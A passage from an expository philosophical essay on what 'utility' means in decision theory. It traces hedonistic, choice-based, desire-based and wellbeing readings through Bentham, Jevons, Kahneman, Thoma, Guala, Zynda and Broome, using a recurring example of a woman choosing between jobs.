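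Whether such people violate expected utility theory depends partly on what the name covers. Bleichrodt and colleagues say these people do violate it, because they take expected utility to be a theory about choices over final wealth. They note that Rubinstein treats it as an abstract theory that can take any kind of outcome. The definition of outcomes used here supports Rubinstein's view, because it includes whatever the agent cares about. If losing 10 euros bothers someone as a loss, the loss is part of the outcome, just as Mara's distance from her father is.

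But only people who care about gains and losses in themselves can use that defence. A woman who decides, after thinking it over, that she only wants these bets to leave her with more money can't use it. If she also maximises expected utility and values each extra dollar no more than the one before, Rabin's theorem applies to her. She must either accept some of the small bets or explain why she would refuse to risk 100 dollars for a billion.

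## The view that utility is pleasure

Bernoulli's logarithm describes how utility grows with wealth, but not what utility is. Many nineteenth-century economists and moral philosophers thought utility was pleasure and the absence of pain, a view they took largely from the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham.

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham defined utility as the "property in any object" that makes it tend to produce benefit, advantage, pleasure, good or happiness, or to prevent their opposites. He added that these all came to the same thing. By this definition, a coat's utility is its tendency to save its owner from the pain of being cold, not the pleasure or relief that results. In a note of 1822, Bentham regretted choosing the word "utility" because "happiness" pointed more clearly to pleasure and pain. He had found that the vagueness of "utility"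 kept people from accepting his principle that we should judge actions by how much happiness they produce.

Applying the principle requires comparing pleasures. Bentham held that the value of a pleasure to one person depends on its intensity, its duration, how certain it is and how soon it will come. Someone judging an act should also consider the pleasure's fecundity (the chance that more pleasure will follow), its purity (the chance that pain will not follow) and its extent (the number of people affected). They then subtract each person's total pain from that person's total pleasure and add up the results.

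Bentham did not expect anyone to do this before every decision, but he thought people already reasoned this way about property. Land is worth more to a buyer if he will hold it longer, get it sooner, or be surer of getting it. Bentham admitted that buyers never consider the intensity of the pleasure, because that depends on what each owner will do with the land. So his example supports the other three dimensions of a single pleasure, but not intensity, which is the hardest to measure.

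### From the object to the feeling

The economist William Stanley Jevons brought Bentham's idea into economics and changed the meaning of "utility" from a property of an object, such as a coat, to the happiness the object brings. In *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), he quoted Bentham's definition and said that it perfectly expressed what economists meant, provided that each person's own inclination decided what was useful. A few pages later, he called utility "actually identical with" the addition to a person's happiness.

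Jevons had a good reason to make the change, since the utility of a quart of water depends on how much water a person already has. A quart a day saves a person's life, several more gallons are useful for cooking and washing, and any water beyond that is worth almost nothing or is a nuisance. The quarts are identical, so their utility can't be a fixed property of water. It is easier to treat utility as the amount of feeling each further quart adds. Jevons called the utility of the last small portion the "final degree of utility", and used it to explain why people set no price on water although they would die without it. Bernoulli had similarly argued that an extra ducat adds less utility the more ducats a person has.

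Jevons also wrote that anything a person is found to desire and work for must have utility for him. This adds a second test of utility to the test of pleasure, and the two tests give the same result only if people work for what will actually please them.

### Edgeworth's unit

If utility is an amount of feeling, it needs a unit. Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), proposed the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. Gustav Fechner, a founder of the experimental study of sensation, had already used just noticeable differences as units for other sensations (Caldini 2020, *On the notion of measurable utility*).

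It is difficult to show that all such increments are equal. Edgeworth argued that if someone preferred one increment to another, it could only be because it was more pleasant, and then it must contain at least two noticeable increments, not one. This argument assumes that people prefer things only for their pleasure, or at least that other motives are irrelevant here. Edgeworth stated that assumption in a parenthesis and conceded that the units could not be proved equal.

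Edgeworth then imagined an instrument, the hedonimeter, that would continually record the intensity of a person's pleasure as a curve. The quantity of happiness in any period would be the area between the curve and the zero line. A person who experienced one unit of intensity for one unit of time would "count for one", and a population's total would be the sum over everyone in it. Jevons had accepted that a person could compare her own pleasures but denied that anyone could compare hers with someone else's. Edgeworth replied that both comparisons rest on the same unprovable axiom.

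### Three separate claims

Bentham's book opens by claiming that pain and pleasure are mankind's "sovereign masters", which determine what people do and point out what they ought to do. Those are two different claims, and Jevons's use of the word "utility" adds a third.

*Psychological hedonism* is the view that only pleasure and pain ultimately motivate people. *Ethical hedonism* is the view that only pleasure and pain are good or bad in themselves. A third claim, about language, is that "utility" means pleasure. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces much of the later confusion to Bentham and his follower John Stuart Mill, who were sympathetic to both kinds of hedonism and did not properly separate what motivates people from what is morally valuable.

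A person can hold any one of these claims and reject the others. A moralist might believe that people pursue only pleasure, and think less of them for it, because she values honesty and knowledge even when nobody enjoys them. Someone else might believe that only pleasure has value but that people constantly give it up for revenge or status. Both could use "utility" in the modern sense, for numbers that match an agent's preferences. A psychologist could instead use "utility" to mean pleasure, while accepting that people want other things and are right to. If Mara would enjoy job B most but takes job C to be near her father, the psychologist can say that job B has the most utility for her without finding her choice puzzling or mistaken.

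The claims also face different objections. Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user any experiences she liked, is an objection to ethical hedonism. A soldier who knowingly chooses a painful death to save his comrades would be a counterexample to psychological hedonism. Psychological hedonists reply that nobody knowingly does this, and that anyone who seems to has wrongly expected to be better off. Only evidence can settle that dispute. If "utility" simply meant pleasure, the rule of maximising expected utility would count the soldier as irrational even though he did what would achieve his aim. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that a critic who thinks he went wrong should criticise his goals rather than his reasoning.

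### Experienced and decision utility

By the middle of the twentieth century, most economists had given up on measuring pleasure. In *Back to Bentham*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) argued that this was premature. They called the pleasure or pain a person feels "experienced utility", and the weight an outcome has in that person's choices "decision utility".

Their example is a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. They have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

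Kahneman and colleagues started from instant utility, the pleasure or pain of a single moment, which people can report as it happens. In one experiment, viewers moved a sliding knob to show how pleasant or unpleasant they found short films. In another, patients rated their discomfort every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. Kahneman and colleagues argued that pleasure is no more private than the loudness of a noise, which psychologists have measured for decades. They also thought that pleasure has a natural zero, as the feeling of temperature does. If a person puts each hand in a pail of warm water, one warmer than the other, eventually neither hand will feel hot or cold. Both hands then have the same neutral feeling, though the water temperatures differ.

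For 53 of the colonoscopy patients, an observer estimated the discomfort instead. A score calculated from the observer's estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later evaluations, where 1 would be a perfect match. A correlation this high would be surprising if every patient used the scale in their own way. But two people who wince alike could still feel different amounts of pain.

### When moments add up

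Edgeworth took it for granted that the happiness in a period is the area under the curve. Kahneman and colleagues worked out what one has to accept for that to be true. Apart from technical assumptions, there are three conditions for the total utility of an episode:

1. Adding a neutral period to an episode does not change its total.
2. Raising the instant utility at any moment does not lower the total.
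3. Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

They proved that these conditions hold if and only if we can rank episodes by

∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is the instant utility at time t and v is a function that never decreases and gives 0 for a neutral moment. The function v is needed because the ratings may be only ordinal.

Adding up the ratings without v requires a stronger condition. Raising the ratings of two episodes by the same number of points for the same length of time must not change the episodes' ranking. A step from 1 to 2 then counts as much as a step from 5 to 6.

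Suppose Mara rates how pleasant her outings are from −10 to 10, where 0 is neutral, and her rating stays constant within each hour.

| Outing | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Concert | 1 | 6 | | 7 |
| Concert, then a crowded bus | 1 | 6 | −2 | 5 |

The concert is worth more than the walk, but not if she has to take the bus home. If her ratings are only ordinal, though, the walk could be worth more even without the bus ride, because any numbers in the same order represent her ratings equally well. For example, if v leaves 1 and 2 unchanged but turns 6 into 4, the concert is worth 5 and the walk is still worth 6.

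The zero point also matters, whereas in von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities it is arbitrary. Adding 2 to each of Mara's ratings puts the walk ahead of the concert, 12 to 11, because the walk is an hour longer and so gains more. Episodes of different lengths can therefore be compared only if a rating of 0 is neutral.

The sum ignores order, so an equally unpleasant bus ride before the concert would also subtract 2 points. If the ride spoiled her mood, her ratings during the concert would be lower, so the sum would include the damage. Kahneman and colleagues relied on this to defend the third condition. The value of an activity depends on what came before it, since whether someone would rather walk or read in the afternoon depends on whether she spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. But they held that what came before a feeling does not affect its value, once the rating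 includes all such effects. They also gave no extra weight to pleasures that come sooner, although Bentham had listed nearness among his dimensions.

The third condition is still the easiest to doubt. The philosopher David Velleman argues that what an event contributes to a life depends on its place in the life's story, so two lives with the same moments in a different order could differ in value. The ratings alone also aren't enough to find v. Someone must judge which whole episodes are better, including how much pleasure makes up for a given pain.

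### Choices that were mistakes

A measure of pleasure has a great advantage over a measure taken from choices because it can show that a choice was a mistake. If utility is whatever a person's choices reveal, the amnesiac's toasters have equal utility and there is nothing wrong with using the one that shocks him. Kahneman and colleagues reported similar failures in people with normal memories, most of whom chose to repeat the longer and more painful of two cold-water trials. If utility is pleasure, an experiment can refute the claim that people maximise it.

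People who define utility by preference have a partial answer. The patient presumably prefers toast without a shock, but he doesn't know which toaster shocks him. The formal theory ranks outcomes, so it can describe his choice as misinformed. But an economist who saw only which toaster he used each morning would never discover the problem, because the evidence for it is his gasp.

The argument also works only where pleasure is what matters. Kahneman and colleagues required a separate value judgement that experienced utility is a relevant standard for the case, so low ratings at job C would not by themselves show that Mara chose badly. They did not endorse Bentham's claim that pleasure and pain are our "sovereign masters", and they argued against the assumption that people generally know what is good for them, not for interference in people's choices.

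Read (2024), in *Back to Kahneman*, suggests two conditions for that separate judgement to be justified. The ratings must capture everything the person feels, but patients who rate their pain may also feel fear, hope or curiosity, which a pain scale could miss. The episode must also leave the rest of the person's life unaffected, and Read could not think of one that does. A party, for example, gives pleasure from the day the invitation arrives and for years afterwards in memory. Even complete ratings might not be enough, since Vincent van Gogh might have preferred his life of struggle to a happier but unremarkable one.

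Read's demand for independence is stricter than necessary. We can show that one option was a mistake if its effects on the rest of life don't outweigh the difference in the ratings. A daily electric shock at breakfast easily meets that standard, but a career or a marriage probably never could.

### Do pleasures share a scale?

Adding up pleasures makes sense only if they have something in common to add. In *Varieties of Hedonism*, Sobel (2002) doubts that all pleasures share a sensation. Walking barefoot through grass with someone you love feels nothing like winning a tense tennis match or eating a good burger. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, himself a hedonist, looked for a feeling common to all pleasures and found only that they all seemed desirable.

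Sobel adds two arguments from earlier philosophers against the idea that pleasure is a sensation. First, any familiar sensation can be pleasant or unpleasant depending on the person and the occasion, but a sensation of pleasure would always have to be welcome. Second, intense sensations distract us, whereas the more a pianist enjoys playing, the easier she finds it to concentrate on the music.

Mill raised a different problem for the sum. He held that people who know both higher and lower pleasures would not give up some higher ones, such as those of the intellect, for any quantity of a lower one. The man with the ill father ranked hours with his father above pay in the same way, and adding up points on a single scale cannot reproduce that ranking. Sobel quotes a good reply from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who would not give up reading fiction for any amount of chocolate, or chocolate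 for any amount of fiction. Since she refuses both trades, her refusal can't show that either pleasure is higher.

One way hedonists can answer the point about sensations is to say that pleasantness is a dimension of experience, not an ingredient in it. A trumpet and a rainstorm sound nothing alike, yet one can be louder than the other. Kahneman and colleagues similarly held that very different pleasures share an attribute that people recognise at once. This seems right for many everyday comparisons, but the fact that people can place a burger and a tennis match on the same scale does not prove that they are perceiving a single quantity.

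The other answer is that pleasure is an attitude. The philosopher Richard Brandt held that a pleasant experience is one that makes the person having it want it to continue for its own sake. Pleasures then need not share a common feeling, and they could be measured by how strongly the person wants them to continue. The argument about mistaken choices still holds, because the amnesiac wants the shock to stop while he feels it, whatever he chose beforehand. But a hedonist who accepts this answer is measuring a kind of desire, limited to what a person wants from the experiences they are having at the time.

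## Whether utility summarises choices or measures desires

Brandt's hedonist measures how strongly people want their present experiences to continue. But people want many things that aren't experiences. Mara wants to be near her father, and a convincing illusion that he was close by would not satisfy her. If we are measuring how strongly people want things, leaving that wish out seems arbitrary, and once we include it, the number for job C no longer measures pleasure. Alternatively, we could ignore her state of mind and record only that she takes job C when she could have had any of the three.

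The pleasure view has two main rivals. The choice view is that a utility function summarises what an agent chooses or would choose, and the desire view is that it measures how strongly the agent wants each outcome. Neither view defines utility as money or pleasure, and both are compatible with the same axioms. They differ on what makes it true that Mara prefers job C to job B. Economists tend to hold the choice view, which philosophers call the behavioural reading of decision theory. Most philosophers prefer the desire view, or mental reading.

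### From pleasure to choice

According to Guala's *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, economists came to the choice view in two steps. They first replaced amounts of pleasure with an index of preferences, mainly through the work of Pareto in 1906 and John Hicks in 1939. Both were ordinalists, so they needed only the order in which a consumer ranked bundles of goods, but they still took that ranking for granted.

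In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to do without the ranking as well. He started from choices and imposed one condition, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this condition, a person who chooses one batch of goods over a second does not also choose the second over the first. Samuelson showed that the standard analysis of consumer demand needed only this condition. Andreoni and Miller used a later, stronger version of it to test generosity.

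Economists have since understood revealed preference in two ways. Some mean only that choices are evidence of preferences, which fits the word "revealed". Others hold that a preference is just a pattern of choice, and historians disagree about whether Samuelson ever held this view. Only the second reading conflicts with the desire view, because someone who believes in desires can also accept that choices are evidence of them.

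Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strong form of the doctrine in "The Case for Mindless Economics" (2008). Dietrich and List (2012), in "Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics", find three claims in it: that choices are the only evidence economists should use to test a theory, that two theories that predict the same choices are the same theory, and that economists should ideally state a theory by representing all the choices it predicts as the maximisation of some function. If one economist thinks Mara acts from duty and another thinks she acts from affection, but both predict the same choices, Gul and Pesendorfer would say the two economists have no disagreement in economics.

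One objection is that a summary of someone's choices can't explain them. The economist Ian Little replied in 1949 that a map of England explains the terrain even though the mapmaker drew it only from the terrain. He is right that we can partly explain a choice by fitting it into a pattern. Mara's refusal of job B makes more sense if we know that she has turned down every other job far from her father. But we still don't know what caused her refusal or what reason she had.

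Even finding the pattern requires assuming that an agent's preferences last from one choice to the next. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (2026) develops a version of the choice view that rejects this assumption. It starts from the work of the economist Murray Rothbard, who also objected to the assumption. He spoke of "demonstrated" preference because he thought a choice shows only what someone prefers at the moment of acting. By his standard, a subject who picked opposite divisions in Andreoni and Miller's two 75-token problems could have changed her mind in between.

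The generosity test rests on Sydney Afriat's 1967 proof that consistent choices fit a single utility function. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* recognises that this result depends on the constancy Rothbard refused to assume. So an economist who wants a utility function must assume that something about the agent stays fixed from one choice to the next, and she can't learn what it is from the choices alone.

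### The case for ignoring motives

The choice view's great advantage is that it applies whether people choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of obligation, or after weeks of thought. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that this is economists' best reason for holding the view, and one that doesn't require a general suspicion of talk about minds. If the choices fit the axioms, a theorist can use the same mathematics whatever produced them.

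The agents can also be animals or organisations. Researchers have applied decision theory to rats, pigeons and monkeys. Guala mentions laboratory mice whose behaviour fitted a demand curve when they had to work for different types of water. In another experiment, hermit crabs that received electric shocks were more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. A theorist can also describe the choices of firms and committees without deciding whether an organisation has feelings.

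Consistency also doesn't require anyone to weigh up the options. Agents with inconsistent preferences risk losing money as the stamp collector did. Ken Binmore, an economist who defends the choice view, gives an evolutionary account of how agents could become consistent without consciously weighing anything. Thoma adds that even unreflective agents could learn to repeat only consistent behaviour. This is plausible for choices that an agent makes often and where mistakes have serious consequences. It's less plausible for choosing a career, which few people do often enough to learn from.

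Philosophers usually reply that this generality leaves out too much, because they want decision theory to give the reasons for a choice, as everyday explanations do. Thoma agrees that decision theory should do this, but argues that the choice view does it better.

In her example, her flatmate sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next, though both were available each day. He can easily explain that she prefers the taste of coffee but had an important meeting on the second day and wanted to stay calm. Writing down a utility function is harder, because if the outcomes are just "coffee" and "tea", she seems to prefer each to the other. He has to describe the outcomes in more detail, including whether she has a meeting, how much caffeine is in the drink, whether she is late, and whether the milk is running out.

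Decision theory therefore deals with preferences between very detailed outcomes, while the flatmate's explanation mentioned a broad desire to stay calm. Thoma argues that a detailed preference explains little even if it is a real state of mind. Suppose a child swaps one card with a picture of a mythical creature for another and explains, "because I preferred it". We still don't know whether she took the card because of its picture or in spite of it. We could watch more swaps and look for what her favourite cards have in common, but then we would be learning from a pattern of choices, and we could do that just as well without assuming that a preference lay behind each swap.

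Thoma argues that working from people's preferences would be no safer than working from their choices, even if we could know those preferences. In her view, a preference in the mind differs from a choice only when someone acts against it, and then the preference can't explain the action. When the two agree, the choice is just as good a guide to the person's broader desires.

She also doubts that people always form detailed preferences. For example, a tired woman with no meeting that day makes coffee, thinking only about how good it will taste. The woman has never considered the option "coffee on a day with no meeting, when I'm not late and there is plenty of milk". Her choices could still be consistent, since she would have made tea if she had had a meeting. If decision theory required a considered judgement about each detailed outcome, it would not apply to this woman. In many psychologists'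 models of choice, people can also decide after looking at only some features of their options.

This is a strong objection to treating utility as a record of judgements that people have already made. It is a much weaker objection to the idea that desires explain choices, because Thoma herself relies on desires for calm and for the taste of coffee. Similarly, Mara's wish to be near her father, rather than her preference for job C, explains why she took that job, even if the preference is a mental state.

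### A restaurant that was open after all

Frank Ramsey wanted to measure beliefs and desires together. He used gambles, an approach von Neumann and Morgenstern later rediscovered. The philosopher David Lewis later described decision theory as "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons". We ordinarily explain a person's action by what she wants and how she believes she can get it. On Lewis's view, decision theory does the same with numbers, using utilities for the strength of desires and probabilities for the strength of beliefs.

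The best argument for the desire view is that choices depend on beliefs as well as desires. Guala imagines that Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli but believes Vesuvio is closed tonight, so he goes to Bella Napoli. Suppose Vesuvio is actually open. An economist who recorded which restaurants were open and where Tony ate would conclude that he prefers Bella Napoli. She would draw the same conclusion about Vincent, who knows that both are open and goes to Bella Napoli because he likes it more. But if someone told both men that Vesuvio was open, only Tony would switch, because their preferences are opposite.

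A defender of the choice view can describe the options as Tony saw them. Tony thought he was choosing between Bella Napoli and a closed restaurant, and he does prefer Bella Napoli to a closed restaurant. Thoma accepts this revision and requires the description of the options to fit what the agent believes or perceives. She considers this a minor concession because a preference is still a choice between options.

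The concession means that the economist must find out what Tony believes, because his choice alone doesn't reveal either his belief or his preference. If she already knew that he preferred Vesuvio, she could infer from his choice that he thought it was closed. If she knew that he thought it was open, she could infer that he preferred Bella Napoli. Guala, following Daniel Hausman and Alexander Rosenberg, concludes that defining preferences purely by behaviour is circular, because it would require defining beliefs purely by behaviour too.

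This is a serious problem for the choice view only if the view was supposed to avoid every claim about what goes on inside an agent. It can't do that even for the mice, since a mouse can only respond to the types of water it has noticed. But a more modest version of the view can still avoid claims about motives. An economist may need to know that Tony thinks Vesuvio is closed without needing to know whether he likes its pizza, its prices or its waiter.

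Dietrich and List also question the reasons for excluding mental states. Sciences often gain new kinds of evidence, as biology did from better microscopes. Dietrich and List see no principled reason to exclude what people say, so in Tony's case the economist could ask him. They add that a theory's subject can go far beyond the evidence for it. Archaeologists, for example, use the pots and pans they dig up to support theories about how people lived.

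These points show that economists are free to believe in desires, but they don't show that desires have the strengths a utility function assigns. Dietrich and List accept that scientists need at least indirect evidence before positing something unobservable. They compare mental states to electrons, which we accept because our best theory of the evidence includes them. They also agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economists shouldn't try to reduce decision theory to brain science. A theory can refer to Tony's belief about a restaurant without describing his neurons.

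### Which desires count?

Supporters of the desire view disagree about what utility includes. Hausman defines a preference as a "total comparative evaluation". Someone prefers X to Y if she evaluates X as better in light of everything she considers relevant. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz counts everything that motivates the agent as part of utility, whether or not she approves of it.

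Hausman's and Schwarz's accounts differ over a dieter who eats a slice of cake while believing that, all things considered, he would do better to leave it. Hausman holds that the dieter prefers to leave the cake and acts against his preference. Schwarz counts the craving among the dieter's motives, so eating the cake can have the higher utility at that moment.

In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg object to accounts like Schwarz's. They argue that if every passing impulse counts, utility no longer captures what the dieter values and is only what remains of his preferences once we set his beliefs aside. We also lose the ordinary description of what happened, that temptation got in the way of what he wanted. They add that many people will drive across town to pay 40 dollars for groceries that cost 50 nearby, but not to pay 2,285 dollars for a computer that costs 2,295. It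 seems more natural to say that these people are bad at comparing savings than that they enjoy the grocery bargain more.

The objection is stronger against some uses of utility than others. A shopkeeper predicting cake sales has to count cravings, but a friend trying to help the dieter should probably give more weight to what the dieter thinks when the cake is out of sight. The shopkeeper and the friend are then using different utility functions.

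### What a representation theorem shows

One argument that utility measures desires relies on a representation theorem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes probabilities as given, but others, such as Leonard Savage's, derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences. If Mara's preferences meet Savage's conditions, they maximise expected utility relative to only one probability function and essentially only one utility function. This uniqueness may suggest that the functions describe her actual beliefs and desires.

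But being able to represent something in a certain way doesn't mean it is that way. Meacham and Weisberg point out that we could represent a cash machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic. They also ask us to imagine that Sherlock Holmes acquires the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but somehow keeps his own preferences. The theorem would assign him the same probabilities and utilities as before, because it takes only his preferences into account.

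Zynda (2000) makes the problem precise in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*. Suppose Mara can either accept job B now or wait for job C. She thinks she has a 60% chance of getting C, and if she doesn't get it, she will have to take job A. With the earlier utilities of 0 for A, 0.7 for B and 1 for C, waiting has an expected utility of 0.6, so she takes B.

Now suppose we describe her beliefs on a different scale by multiplying each probability by 9 and adding 1. Her belief that she will get job C has strength 6.4, her belief that she won't has strength 4.6, and certainty has strength 10. These numbers break the laws of probability, because the strengths for two possibilities that can't both happen add up to 11, which is more than certainty. We can still predict her choices if we also change the rule. For each possible outcome, multiply its utility by the strength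 of the belief and then subtract the utility once:

- waiting: (6.4 × 1 − 1) + (4.6 × 0 − 0) = 5.4
- taking job B: 10 × 0.7 − 0.7 = 6.3

Both results are nine times the expected utilities, and the same is true for any other option, so the new rule always picks the same option as the old one. We therefore can't tell from Mara's preferences whether her beliefs obey the laws of probability and she maximises expected utility, or her beliefs break those laws and she follows the new rule.

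One could reply that the two descriptions differ only in notation, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft on the philosopher Edward Elliott's website, defends this reply for Zynda's example, but also describes alternatives that differ in more than notation.

One of these uses the fact that a prize may be worth more in some circumstances than in others. Suppose Mara treats every bet on her father's health as if there were a 60% chance that he would get worse. She may believe that. Or she may think the chance is only 30%, but that any prize would be worth three and a half times as much to her if he did get worse, perhaps because she would have to pay for his care. The weights she gives to a prize if he gets worse and if he doesn't are in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4 in the first case, and 0.3 × 3.5 to 0.7 × 1, or 1.05 to 0.7, in the second. These ratios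 are equal, so she would make the same choice between any two such bets in either case.

On the strictest choice view, the two descriptions of Mara are equivalent because they represent the same preferences. That is hard to believe, since in one she expects her father to get worse and in the other she expects him not to. She could tell us which is true, and we could probably also tell from how worried she was. If economists use such evidence, as Dietrich and List think they should, they can often distinguish between descriptions that fit the same bets.

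This also creates a problem for Lewis. He hoped to show that someone who knew only the physical facts about a person, including how she was disposed to behave, could work out what she believed and desired. The interpreter would first infer her preferences from her behaviour, then use a representation theorem to find her beliefs and desires. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, argue that any existing theorem will either leave several interpretations open, not apply to ordinary people, or require information that the interpreter can't get. Mara's bets illustrate how several interpretations could remain open.

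Desires may still exist and have strengths, but supporters of the desire view need evidence beyond the theorem. Meacham and Weisberg recommend a modest approach, which treats belief and desire as ideas from everyday psychology and uses empirical research to find out how far they can be measured.

### Describing people and advising them

Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, concludes that the mental reading is better for describing how people choose, but that we can't do without the behavioural one for saying how they ought to choose.

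The restaurant example makes the descriptive half of this claim easy to accept, since we need Tony's beliefs and desires to predict what he will do when he learns that Vesuvio is open. Thoma would agree about Tony's beliefs but would prefer to read his utilities as a summary of his choices.

The other half may seem surprising, because advice is usually about how to get what we want. But suppose psychologists could measure the strength of desires without using gambles, and found that Mara's desires for jobs A, B and C had strengths of 0, 0.49 and 1. She still won't give up job B for less than a 70% chance of job C. If rationality required her to maximise the expected strength of her desires, she would have to accept a 60% chance, since 0.6 is more than 0.49.

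Her preferences satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. She ranks lotteries by the average of the square roots of the strengths of her desires. These square roots are 0, 0.7 and 1, and they are the utilities that von Neumann and Morgenstern's method gives her. She may just be cautious about risking something she wants. The axioms justify maximising the average of these utilities, but they give her no reason to maximise the average strength of her desires. A supporter of the desire view who thinks she should do that needs another argument.

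The choice view avoids this problem but offers rather little guidance. If Mara's utilities merely summarise her preferences, then advising her to maximise expected utility is only advising her to keep her preferences consistent with the axioms. She would still not know how much caution is reasonable, or how much her father should matter compared with her work. Meacham and Weisberg go further and deny that representation theorems can justify the rule of maximising expected utility at all, because the argument from the theorem to the rule depends on the same sort of psychological claim that they reject.

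In *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, Richard Bradley traces part of the confusion to a failure to separate measuring beliefs and desires from justifying claims about what rational beliefs and desires are like. For example, we could measure Mara's desires well and still have to work out how she should act on them when the outcome is uncertain.

### Preferences as dispositions

Guala thinks preferences are dispositions, like the solubility of salt, and rejects both the view that they are behaviour and the view that they must be mental states. Salt is soluble because it dissolves in water, and people knew this long before chemists could explain it. Similarly, an agent with a preference tends to choose in a certain way under certain circumstances, which include its beliefs.

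Different causes can produce the same disposition. In another of Guala's examples, Tony once fell ill after eating pepperoni pizza and has since refused it three times. The first time he had a gut feeling against it, the second time he remembered the illness and decided not to risk it, and the third time he avoided it out of habit. He prefers not to eat pepperoni pizza on all three occasions, although no single mental process explains all his refusals.

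Sometimes the cause may not be psychological. Suppose someone has to choose between three cars, and a university committee has to choose between three job candidates, with the options labelled X, Y and Z in each case.

| Order, best first | Car buyer | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | by comfort | first member |
| Z, X, Y | by speed | second member |
| Y, Z, X | by price | third member |

The buyer compares two cars at a time and picks the one that is better in two of the three respects, while the committee compares two candidates at a time by majority vote. Both prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so neither has a utility function. The buyer uses this method to save effort, and might get a consistent ranking by thinking harder about how much each feature matters. If more thought leaves the committee members' rankings unchanged, the university must change the voting rule to remove the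 circle.

Dietrich and List could still call the committee's preferences mental. In the published version of their paper (2016), which Guala quotes, they describe preferences as states that play the role of motivating an agent's actions, and they could say that something in the committee plays this role. Guala admits that the disagreement is partly about words, but he thinks this definition misses what economists are arguing about, which is how much psychology they need. Economists use preferences to explain behaviour, while psychologists explain why people have those preferences. Psychologists might ask, for example, why the Rotterdam students were more cautious when a bet could lose them money, and they could do so without replacing the idea of a preference.

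This seems the best account of what a preference is. It allows for Tony's false belief and covers the tired coffee drinker, who is disposed to make tea on the day of a meeting whether or not she has thought about it. It also doesn't count every regular behaviour as a preference. Guala says that if a drug user would take the same amount whatever it cost, his habit would fall outside the theory of choice.

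But it leaves open what cardinal utility measures. Mara is disposed to refuse any chance of job C below 70%, which is enough to give job B a utility of 0.7. She might have that disposition because she wants B nearly as much as C, or because she wants it much less but hates taking risks. Only the desire view is meant to distinguish these explanations.

### What happens to pleasure

On the choice view, pleasure is irrelevant to what "utility" means. Job C has the highest utility for Mara because she would choose it, whether or not she would enjoy it. A committee can have a utility function without enjoying anything. Economists might still find that people usually choose what they expect to enjoy, but this would be a fact about people, like the fact that they usually buy less of something when its price rises.

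On the desire view, pleasure matters to the extent that Mara wants it. She would give up 30,000 a year to do job B rather than job A, presumably because she would enjoy B more. She would also give up some of that enjoyment, and another 10,000, to be near her father. Enjoyment is one of her motives, and we could estimate its strength by offering her jobs that differ only in pay and enjoyment. Someone else might care about enjoyment much more, or hardly at all. A psychological hedonist has to claim that pleasure is the only thing anyone wants for its own sake, and that Mara wants to live near her father only because she expects to feel better there.

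## The view that utility measures a person's good

Many economists and philosophers use "utility" to mean a person's good, or how well things go for that person. If job C has the highest utility in this sense, Mara's life would go best if she took it. Her wish to be near her father explains why she takes job C, but it doesn't settle whether the job is good for her. She might take it knowing that she'll be lonelier there.

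The philosopher John Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, describes how economists came to use the word in both ways. When they explain behaviour, a person's utility is the number that represents her preferences. When they judge policies, they often write the value of a policy as a function of everyone's utilities, W(u₁, u₂, … uₙ), and there "utility" means wellbeing. Treating the two as the same quantity requires two assumptions:

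1. A person always prefers whichever of two things is better for her, and only that one.
2. The numbers that von Neumann and Morgenstern's method produces measure how much better it is for her.

Philosophers have argued about the word "utility" itself. *What is Utility?* (Haslett, 1990) argues that understanding utility better would help us understand "personal welfare", or what is in people's best interests. Broome objected to using "utility" for a person's good in 1991, when few philosophers did so. The economist Amartya Sen commented in *Utility* (1991), and Broome answered in *A Reply to Sen* (1991). Sen continued to use the word for happiness or the fulfilment of desire, depending on which version of utilitarianism he was discussing. Broome still thinks the usage does damage, and that "good", "wellbeing" and "benefit" are all we need. Changing the word would make the two assumptions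 harder to adopt without noticing, though it wouldn't show whether they are true.

### Preferring what is worse for oneself

Some economists make the first assumption because they think people form their preferences by working out what would be better for them. Self-sacrifice is evidence against this. In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. A person acts from sympathy when someone else's suffering makes her own life worse, so that helping him also helps her. She acts from commitment when she chooses something she expects to be worse for her than another available option.

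If Mara would be sick with worry far from her father, job C may well be the best job for her. But suppose she would have a better life in job B and turns it down because she thinks she has a duty to him. Then she prefers C even though B is better for her. We should expect such cases under Hausman's definition of preference, which counts everything Mara considers relevant, including her father's needs.

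Other economists make the assumption because they think a person's good consists in getting what she prefers. On this view, Mara's sacrifice is impossible by definition, because job C is best for her if she prefers it. Events a person never learns about can also be good for her. In *Modern utilitarianism*, Broome gives the example of a parent who prefers that her children prosper after her death. If they do, her preference is satisfied, but she isn't alive to feel any satisfaction.

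False beliefs cause a different problem. A patient may prefer a worthless treatment because she thinks it works. Broome reports that most authors therefore use idealised preferences, which are what the person would prefer if she were rational and well informed. This solves the patient's case but doesn't help with Mara, who already knows everything relevant about both jobs.

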